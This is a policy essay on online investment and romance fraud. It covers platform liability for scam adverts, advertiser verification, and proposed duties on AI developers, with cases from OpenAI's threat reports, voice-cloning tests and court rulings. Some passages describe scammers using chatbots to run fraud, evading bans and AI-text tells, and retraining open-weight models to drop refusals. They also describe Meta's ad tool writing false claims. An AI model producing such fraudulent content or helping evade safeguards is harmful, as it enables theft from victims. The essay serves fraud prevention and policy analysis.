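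Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires the largest social media and search services to take proportionate steps to prevent people from encountering fraudulent adverts, and to remove such adverts quickly once they know about them. Ofcom, the communications regulator, must issue a Fraudulent Advertising Code setting out how services can comply, but more than three years after the act passed, the code is still only a proposal. The act's rules on fraud in ordinary posts have applied since March 2025, so a fraudster's unpaid post is now more tightly regulated than the same message in a paid advert.

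The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram had been shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission thinks Meta failed to assess repeated tactics, such as AI-made videos of public figures praising an investment, and failed to detect fake accounts that post scam adverts in bulk. It wants Meta to identify who is behind its adverts, for example by verifying them, and to exchange warnings with banks.

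Meta "firmly" rejects the Commission's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026), and can still argue its case. The Commission took two years and eight months to reach them. If it confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Based on 2024 turnover, the maximum would be about $9.9 billion, roughly what Meta expected verifying all its advertisers to cost in the first year. But the Commission's first fine under the act, against X in December 2025, was only €120 million.

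| Place | Rule on scam adverts | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Verify all advertisers | $180,000 for each unverified scam advert |
| Singapore | Verify advertisers, and obey police orders | S$1 million per order, plus a daily sum |
| Hong Kong | Voluntary charter | None |
| Britain | Prevent and remove fraudulent adverts, once Ofcom's code is in force | 10% of worldwide revenue |
| EU | Assess and reduce the risk | 6% of worldwide turnover |

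The EU and Britain can impose the largest fines, but only after proving that a company's systems as a whole are inadequate. Taiwan can fine a company for a single scam advert that ran without a check on the advertiser.

European consumer groups want the Commission to go further. *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* (2026), from their umbrella organisation BEUC, reports that Meta rejected their complaints about nearly 43% of the adverts they flagged as illegal. The Austrian regulator RTR found that Meta does remove many scam adverts. In its *Analyse des Betrugsökosystems Online-Werbung auf Meta-Plattformen*, 62.4% of the scam adverts identified were already gone when researchers collected their data. Most had run for only days or hours, but new ones kept appearing. A few hours can be enough to fill a WhatsApp group, so removing an advert after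 it has run is much less useful than refusing to run it.

### Who is responsible for somebody else's advert?

Victims could also sue the platforms. The main obstacle is hosting immunity, a legal rule that, within limits, shields a platform from liability for content posted by others. In 2026, courts in Germany and California ruled on the fake adverts featuring financial experts and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

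In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for illegal content if the platform doesn't know the content is illegal, or removes it quickly on finding out. Finanzfluss reported more than 1,000 adverts from over 300 accounts to Meta, and had to assign one employee full-time to find and report them. In August 2024 alone it reported almost 260, and Meta took up to 62 days to remove some (Nicolas, 2026, *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Facebook und Instagram*). Kehl and his company, Finanzfluss, sued under German law, which protects people and companies against misuse of their names and images.

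Meta argued that it was a neutral host with no knowledge of the individual adverts. On 16 September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected this argument because Meta's auction decides which adverts appear, when, and in what order. The EU's highest court had ruled in June that a platform whose algorithm determines how content spreads has control over that content and loses its immunity as a host (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026, *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption*).

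The Frankfurt court ordered Meta to stop publishing such adverts, to disclose how much it earned from them and to pay for future harm to the claimant. ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesman who rejects the ruling and says the company removed more than 159 million scam adverts in the past year, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta can still appeal. The man who lost €50,000 gets nothing directly from the ruling because he wasn't a party to the case.

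In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a platform from liability for content that somebody else created, even if the platform knows about it. On 24 March 2026 Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, decided two cases about adverts for Chinese penny stocks. The fraudsters allegedly drew people into WhatsApp groups, persuaded them to buy nearly worthless shares and sold their own at the inflated price.

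*Suddeth v. Meta* closely resembled Kehl's case. Two Florida financial advisers sued because fraudsters had used their faces in adverts, which they argued Meta's algorithms had spread. Judge Seeborg dismissed the claim because the fraudsters alone had created the false content. The advisers amended their complaint, and Meta has again asked the court to dismiss it under Section 230, according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026).

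Investors who had bought the shares brought *Bouck v. Meta*, arguing that Meta's generative AI advertising tools had written some of the false claims. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Judge Seeborg refers to an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advert about earning 10% a week, which, compounded, would turn $1,000 into about $142,000 in a year. The tool produced several adverts, including new text about steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg ruled that Section 230 doesn't protect a platform that generates false statements itself. Meta said its automated review might not have noticed the fraud, but Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software for that job.

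In June Seeborg still dismissed the investors' case because, if Meta had helped write the false statements, the claim was one of securities fraud, and a 1998 law blocks group lawsuits over securities fraud under state law. The investors could try again under federal securities law, but *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, expresses doubt that they could succeed. In July another judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason.

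| | Frankfurt | California |
|---|---|---|
| Platform ranks and targets the advert | Loses immunity | Keeps immunity |
| Platform's AI writes part of the advert | Not decided | Can lose immunity |
| Outcome by December 2026 | Meta must stop the adverts and pay, but can appeal | Investors' case dismissed, advisers' case continuing |

The 1998 law applies to shares traded on national exchanges, so it shouldn't block claims by people who paid an advance fee or sent money to a fake trading site. For these victims, the March decision may matter more than the June one. But the March decision doesn't bind other judges, and it rested on the investors' allegations, which they hadn't yet had to prove. It also gives platforms such as Meta an incentive to protect themselves by switching off their AI writing tools, which wouldn't reduce fraud much because fraudsters would use other companies' tools to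 write their adverts.

### The case against liability

Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Johnson (2026) criticises the Frankfurt ruling in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*. She argues that ranking content automatically doesn't mean knowing what is in it, and that platforms can't know about every illegal item they carry. In her view, liability punishes the wrong party and doesn't deter fraudsters. She adds that it could push platforms to give up targeted advertising, which would hurt small businesses and charities that have to stretch small budgets.

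Her argument is strong for ordinary posts, which people publish in huge numbers and for free. The Frankfurt court's reasoning also covers the ranking of users' posts in their feeds, so it could make platforms responsible for nearly everything they show. Her argument is weaker for paid adverts, because Meta reviews an advert before running it, charges for it, and already estimates how likely the advertiser is to be a fraudster. The argument for making banks pay applies here too, because a platform can spot a suspicious advertiser far more easily than each of the thousands of people who see its adverts. Preventing fraudsters from advertising also makes it harder for them to find victims, whether or not it deters them.

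Liability can still lead platforms to remove too much. Suppose a new advertiser would bring in $50 and each scam advert could cost the platform $180,000. The platform would then expect to lose money on any advertiser with more than a 1 in 3,600 chance of fraud, and almost any unknown business might exceed that threshold. Taiwan's rule reduces this problem because the fine applies to unverified scam adverts, so a platform can protect itself by checking who advertisers are instead of refusing everyone who looks slightly risky. Such checks would not protect a platform under a court order to prevent all adverts of a certain kind.

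The direct cost of verifying advertisers is modest. A company that verifies them for Google quoted Meta at least $20 each, which a shop could afford even if the platform passed it on. Meta already charges up to $349.99 a month for a badge that includes verification and customer support. Meta's forecast also suggests that most honest advertisers would stay. About 45% of its 2024 revenue came from unverified sources, and it expected to lose at most 4.8% of its total revenue by blocking those who didn't verify. That is about a tenth of the revenue from unverified sources.

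The burden of identity checks would fall mostly on people who lack the right documents, such as a migrant selling food from home, or who have good reason to stay anonymous. Regulators could require platforms to check advertisers' identities without publishing them, at least for small advertisers with no political message. They could also ask platforms how many people failed or abandoned the check, and how many of those later proved to be genuine.

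### A false identity, or no advert at all

Even without AI, some fraudsters get past advertiser verification. Google has verified most of its advertisers, yet heise online's *Google liable for fraudulent ads as a disruptive party under the DSA* reports that a Düsseldorf court confirmed an injunction against the company over phishing adverts aimed at customers of Skinport, a market for video game items. Kehl believes that letterbox companies in Asia are behind many of the adverts that use his face, and such companies can have genuine registration papers. Fraudsters can also hijack an honest advertiser's verified account.

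AI-made faces and documents make identity checks easier to beat, but the checks can still help if each new identity costs money. A fraudster whose advert is removed after a few hours can replace it almost for free. Paying $100 for a false identity hardly matters to a campaign that takes $100,000 from its victims, but it would matter more if platforms limited what a newly verified advertiser could spend. At $1.30 per thousand views, a limit of $50 buys about 38,000 views, so a fraudster would need about 26 identities to reach a million people. The platform would also have more chances to notice that those identities share a payment card, a phone or a web address. Honest newcomers would face the same limit, so platforms would need to lift it quickly for those who attracted no complaints.

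Checking advertisers may also stay effective longer than checking adverts. The investors in the *Bouck* case counted at least 86 variations of the adverts that used one Bank of America strategist's face. AI makes such variations easy to produce, so a filter that looks for copies of a reported advert soon misses new ones, whereas a ban on an identified advertiser covers all 86.

But many frauds don't need an advert. Meta's staff estimated in December 2024 that its users faced 22 billion scam attempts a day through unpaid posts, profiles and messages, compared with 15 billion scam adverts. Romance fraud often starts with a message from a stranger. In 2022 Meta found a network of at least 100,000 accounts that posed as American soldiers in war zones and sent millions of messages a week. If compulsory verification makes adverts harder to place, some fraudsters will probably switch to messages,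 where AI can now do most of the work.

Platforms can't read encrypted WhatsApp messages, but they can see how old an account is, how many strangers it contacts and how often people report it. Regulators could require platforms to act on that information. Singapore started with a narrow rule in November 2025, when it ordered Apple and Google to stop accounts on their messaging services from posing as government agencies.

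Faster responses to reports would also help when scammers hijack a genuine account, which verification wouldn't prevent. In October 2024 somebody hijacked the Facebook account of a Canadian air force recruiter and used it to tell her friends that she had got rich from cryptocurrency. She reported it immediately, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later a former army officer who had worked with her told her that he had lost C$40,000. By the time Meta took the account down, at least four other military colleagues had lost money, and police had traced C$65,000 of the victims' money to Nigeria. Taiwan demanded that Meta respond within 24 hours to reports of fraud in financial adverts. The same deadline for hijacked accounts would probably have saved the officer's money.

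## Can the makers of AI tools be made to police fraud?

Checks on advertisers don't affect scammers who start with a private message, but those scammers may use an AI service to write or translate it. Governments could require the company that runs the service to know its customers, watch for signs of fraud and cut off the people behind it, much as a court order required Western Union to do. AI developers already do some of this voluntarily. Their reports describe many fraudsters they have found, but give little evidence that banning them reduces fraud.

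### A dating agency in Cambodia

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, first reported banning scammers in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). The scammers were running a romance fraud from Cambodia. The company has since reported banning groups that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria.

The following year's report, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has the most detailed case. A group very likely based in Cambodia ran a fake dating agency for Indonesian men. Its staff wrote adverts with ChatGPT and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram, where workers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "missions", such as a hotel deposit. Once a man had sent as much as he could, the workers blocked him.

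The scammers' messages suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of men at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify either figure. OpenAI also gives one demand for 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point, when the sum was worth about $1,200.

This case is more automated than anything described by the scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed, but people still took over when it was time to collect money. OpenAI found in 2025 that most scammers used ChatGPT for simple tasks, mainly translation. A model can't usefully refuse to translate "Good morning, did you sleep well?", so developers have to look at what an account does over days or weeks. Refusals would work better against forgery, because few honest users need fake documents. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian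 group that used its models to make images of passports and legal notices, and an earlier group that got a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association.

### How OpenAI found them, and what they did next

Several of these investigations began with luck or a tip. The 2026 investigation into the Cambodian forgers started with a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a scam centre that sent bulk texts to American phones, one of which belonged to an OpenAI investigator. Another group, described in OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), had also texted an OpenAI investigator a few months earlier. Its recruitment messages, written in six languages including Swahili and Haitian Creole, offered high pay for trivial tasks.

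OpenAI reports that large scam centres usually try to restart after being banned, and change some of their habits to avoid detection. Some told the model to remove em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp banned one centre's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

OpenAI says it took steps in 2026 to make it harder for the Cambodian forgers to return, but it doesn't say how many accounts it banned or how many came back. The most useful figures would be the median time between an account's first fraudulent use and its ban, and the share of banned groups that OpenAI caught again within three months.

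OpenAI also took part in October's Joint Disruption Week against West African networks. The Justice Department said the companies acted voluntarily, removed accounts and shared intelligence (IANS, *US-led scam crackdown removes 3.7 million social media accounts*, 2026), but OpenAI's own contribution is unclear. The department credited all the companies together with removing 3.7 million accounts, pages and groups, while Meta gave the same figure for Facebook and Instagram alone (Martin, *West African scam compounds raided, more than 100 suspected trafficking victims 'rescued'*, 2026). Either the other companies removed very few, or the total excludes their removals.

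### Would Western Union's rules fit?

The Western Union order works by counting complaints, which is possible because victims know which company carried their money. A victim who got a charming message in good Indonesian does not know whether ChatGPT, another model or a person wrote it. AI developers therefore receive almost no complaints from victims, too few for a similar rule to work.

Messaging services, banks and police could supply the missing information, as WhatsApp did. Regulators could require a developer to investigate such a lead within a set time, as Western Union must do with a suspicious shop.

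Companies that build products on another company's model are a closer equivalent to money-transfer agents. An August 2025 threat report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that helped people write romance scam messages and advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence. Anthropic's direct customer was whoever ran the bot, not the people using it, just as Western Union dealt with the shop rather than the man collecting the cash. Developers could require resellers to identify their own users, or at least cut off resellers whose traffic is mostly fraud.

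Banning ordinary accounts would cost fraudsters much less. In the earlier example, the wide AI campaign wasted about 10,000 conversations and made about $98,000. If the developer banned the fraudster after every 100 conversations and a new account cost $50 to set up, the bans would cost the fraudster about $5,000 and leave a profit of about $93,000. An identity check would raise the price of a new account, but even at $500 each the campaign would make about $48,000.

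### Reading everybody's conversations

Developers could catch more fraudsters by scanning every conversation, but most of the people they flagged would be innocent. Suppose a billion people use AI services and 100,000 of them are fraudsters. A scanner that caught 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90,000 fraudsters and about a million innocent people. Staff would then have to read all these people's private conversations or ban them without checking.

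A filter that reacted only to the text users submit could flag up to three potential victims for every scammer. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message to ask whether it's genuine gives the model much the same text as a scammer who pastes it in to ask for a better version.

Starting from a lead is far less intrusive. If WhatsApp reports a group of scam accounts, OpenAI can look for accounts with the same phone numbers, payment cards or internet addresses, and read only those accounts' conversations. This will miss some fraudsters, including any who never contact an investigator. I'd accept that, because conversations with AI models can include medical worries, marriage problems and legal trouble, and the fraudsters who lose access have other ways to get their messages written.

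### Voice clones and borrowed faces

The argument for strict duties is stronger for voice cloning, since few honest users need to copy somebody else's voice, and those who do can ask that person's permission. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning services in 2025. Four let its researchers clone a voice from a public recording with no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Another, Resemble AI, asked for a recording made on the spot, but the researchers got round this by playing an old recording through a computer's speaker.

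A better check is to have the speaker read a randomly chosen sentence aloud and compare that voice with the sample. A scammer who has taken a clip of someone's daughter from Instagram can't make her read the sentence. He could generate the reading with another cloning tool, but then he no longer needs the service.

Voice-cloning companies can also trace what their customers make. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs had suspended the account of the person who made the clone. He could be traced because he had used a commercial service.

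Sellers of face-swapping software are much less likely to cooperate. Wired has reported that scammers use Haotian AI, which is sold through Telegram and changes a person's face during a live video call. A company that depends on scammers for its income has no reason to find out who they are. Police would do better to treat such sellers like the launderers on Telegram markets, by closing their channels and asking Tether to freeze their wallets. Both measures have limits, as the quick recovery of Huione's market showed.

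### Who the rules apply to

Most existing rules apply to the person who deceives, who is already breaking the law. Under a rule in force since April 2024, the FTC can seek penalties from anyone who poses as a business or a government agency. In February 2024 it proposed extending the rule to impersonation of private individuals, and to companies that supply a tool when they know, or have reason to know, that customers will use it for impersonation. The provision on suppliers would have given AI companies a duty close to Western Union's, but the FTC hadn't adopted it by the end of 2025.

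The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone companies, ruled in February 2024 that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law. Callers therefore need consent before using one, and people who receive illegal calls can sue for at least $500 per call. Scammers in countries such as Cambodia are unlikely to pay, so the ruling has more effect on companies that carry calls. After a robocall imitated President Biden's voice, the FCC fined the political consultant behind it $6 million. Lingo Telecom, the phone company that carried the call, paid $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

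The EU and China put duties on developers too. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required them to mark synthetic sound, pictures, video and text so that software can recognise it, with a few more months for systems already on sale. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Since September 2025 China has required both visible or audible labels and labels hidden in the file. Since 2023 it has also required providers of such tools to verify users' identities and to remind users who edit someone's face or voice to get that person's consent. If users ask for content without a visible label, the provider must keep a record of their identity for at least six months.

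| Rule | In force | Who has a duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC impersonation rule | Since April 2024 | The impersonator | Doesn't cover posing as a relative |
| FCC ruling on AI voices | Since February 2024 | The caller | Offenders abroad ignore it |
| EU AI Act, labelling | Since August 2026 | Developers, and people who use deepfakes | Fraudsters can remove labels |
| Chinese identity checks and labelling | Since 2023 and 2025 | Providers, and platforms that spread the content | Covers services for the public in China |
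| US SCAM Act | No, introduced in February 2026 | Social media companies | Covers adverts, not AI tools |

Chinese identity checks on AI users come closest to the Western Union model. They give the police a name, but they also let the state see who asked an AI for what, so a democracy should hesitate to copy them for ordinary chatbots. Limiting the checks to voice cloning and large commercial customers would do much less harm to privacy.

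Congress hasn't moved in that direction. The SCAM Act would make social media companies take reasonable steps to verify advertisers, Martin reports, and a presidential order on fraud earlier in 2026 imposed no direct new duties on technology companies. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a bill from November 2025, would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI, but that matters little to offenders who are never arrested. In Britain, Ofcom's proposed code would have platforms test AI tools for weaknesses criminals could exploit, according to Anadolu's *UK backs tougher rules to make tech firms tackle online financial scams*.

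Victims might also sue AI developers. The California ruling that Section 230 doesn't protect text written by Meta's advertising tool could weaken other developers' immunity. But a victim would first have to find out which model wrote the messages.

### Models that nobody can switch off

Any duty on providers leaves a large gap, because the developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. A fraudster who runs a copy on his own computer has no account to ban and leaves no record with the developer. He can also retrain the copy so that it no longer refuses to help with fraud.

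Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. Models from 2024 and early 2025 could already win strangers' trust, so an open-weight model three months behind today's best should be more than good enough for fraud.

Fraudsters seem to use commercial AI services heavily, as did the scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. A subscription is cheap and easy to use, while running a good open-weight model takes a powerful computer and somebody who can set it up. But this evidence comes from compounds in one region, and open-weight models have improved a lot since the interviews. OpenAI's reports can't show how many fraudsters use open-weight models instead, because OpenAI sees only those who use its own models.

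OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that groups it has banned increasingly seem to combine AI models from different companies. The clearest example of switching models is a propaganda campaign rather than a fraud. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the user's later messages suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider operation also ran Chinese models on its own machines.

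Strict duties on commercial AI providers would probably lead fraudsters to switch to open-weight models. Small groups without technical skills would lose the most, while a scam compound with 300 staff could hire someone to run such a model. Bans can raise a fraudster's costs only up to the price of running an open-weight model, because he can switch once commercial services cost more than that. Companies that rent out computing power could cut off known fraudsters, but a small model that translates well will run on an ordinary gaming computer.

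Police could find out how many fraudsters have already switched. They seized 303 devices from a compound near Accra in October's operation, and Martin reports that forensic work on seized devices continues. Recording which AI services and downloaded models the fraudsters used on those devices would give a better answer than any AI company can.

### The scammers' own files

Fraudsters tell chatbots a great deal about their operations. The fake dating agency's staff had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, his status, the workers assigned to him and the amount they hoped to take in a final payment, which they called the "kill" value. A user in the same network gave his occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. The group behind the forged passports kept records of workers' debts, fines and loan repayments, and some of its conversations mentioned detention and escape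 attempts.

Records like these could link small losses that police would otherwise never connect. A single scammer's account might list hundreds of victims. It might also identify people who are still paying, and police could warn them, as the FBI does in Operation Level Up. OpenAI describes the list of victims and the bans but does not mention any attempt to warn the men on the list.

The records are hard to use, however. A detective in Oslo wouldn't know which AI company to ask, or whether the scammer had used one. If she did know, she would have to go through mutual legal assistance, and much of the material might be gone before she got an answer. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. A request to preserve the data would help, but only if she made it before the company erased the data.

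US law lets online services hand over people's messages without a warrant in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. This exception might cover a captive planning to escape from a scam compound, but it wouldn't cover a pensioner about to send his savings to a scammer. Lawyers disagree about whether a conversation with an AI model counts as a message under that law.

A modest rule would avoid much of this. It could require a developer that bans a group for organised fraud to keep the records for a year and tell a designated police unit that they exist. Officers would still need a warrant to read them. The developer could also pass victims' phone numbers to the messaging service, which could put a warning into the chat. None of this requires scanning other people's conversations, since the company has already investigated the banned accounts. The rule would need strict limits on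 what counts as organised fraud, because some governments would want the same information about their critics.

### During the call

None of this helps a mother who is listening to her daughter's cloned voice begging for money. Labels and watermarks may not help her either. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the sound that software can detect and people can't hear. It works only if the scammer's tool adds it, the phone line preserves it, and the mother's phone checks for it. Resemble AI has released a free voice-cloning model called Chatterbox that watermarks everything it produces, but anyone who can edit a few lines of code can switch the watermark off.

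Detectors that check audio for signs of a fake don't need the scammer's cooperation, but they do need to recognise the output of whatever tool he used. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had come across online in 2024, and open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower than on older test recordings. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained analysts. Fakes are harder to detect over a phone line, which strips out some of the detail that detectors use.

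Even a perfect detector of AI voices could not establish whether a call is fraudulent. Clinics and delivery firms use AI voices for legitimate calls, and some people who have lost their speech through illness talk with a clone of their own voice. The more common such calls become, the less an artificial voice indicates fraud.

The Scam Detection feature on Google's Pixel phones listens for requests typical of scammers, such as an urgent transfer, and warns the user during the call. It works the same way whether or not the voice is cloned. The analysis happens on the phone, so Google doesn't receive the conversation, and the feature is off by default. Google has also worked with British banks to test a warning and a 30-second pause when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller.

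Such a pause gives the mother time to hang up and call her daughter's own number, a check that would also have exposed the fake colleagues in the Arup case. Families can also agree on an emergency password, as the FBI advises. Both measures depend on a frightened person remembering them, so a bank that holds the payment for a day still gives the victim a useful second chance to catch the fraud.
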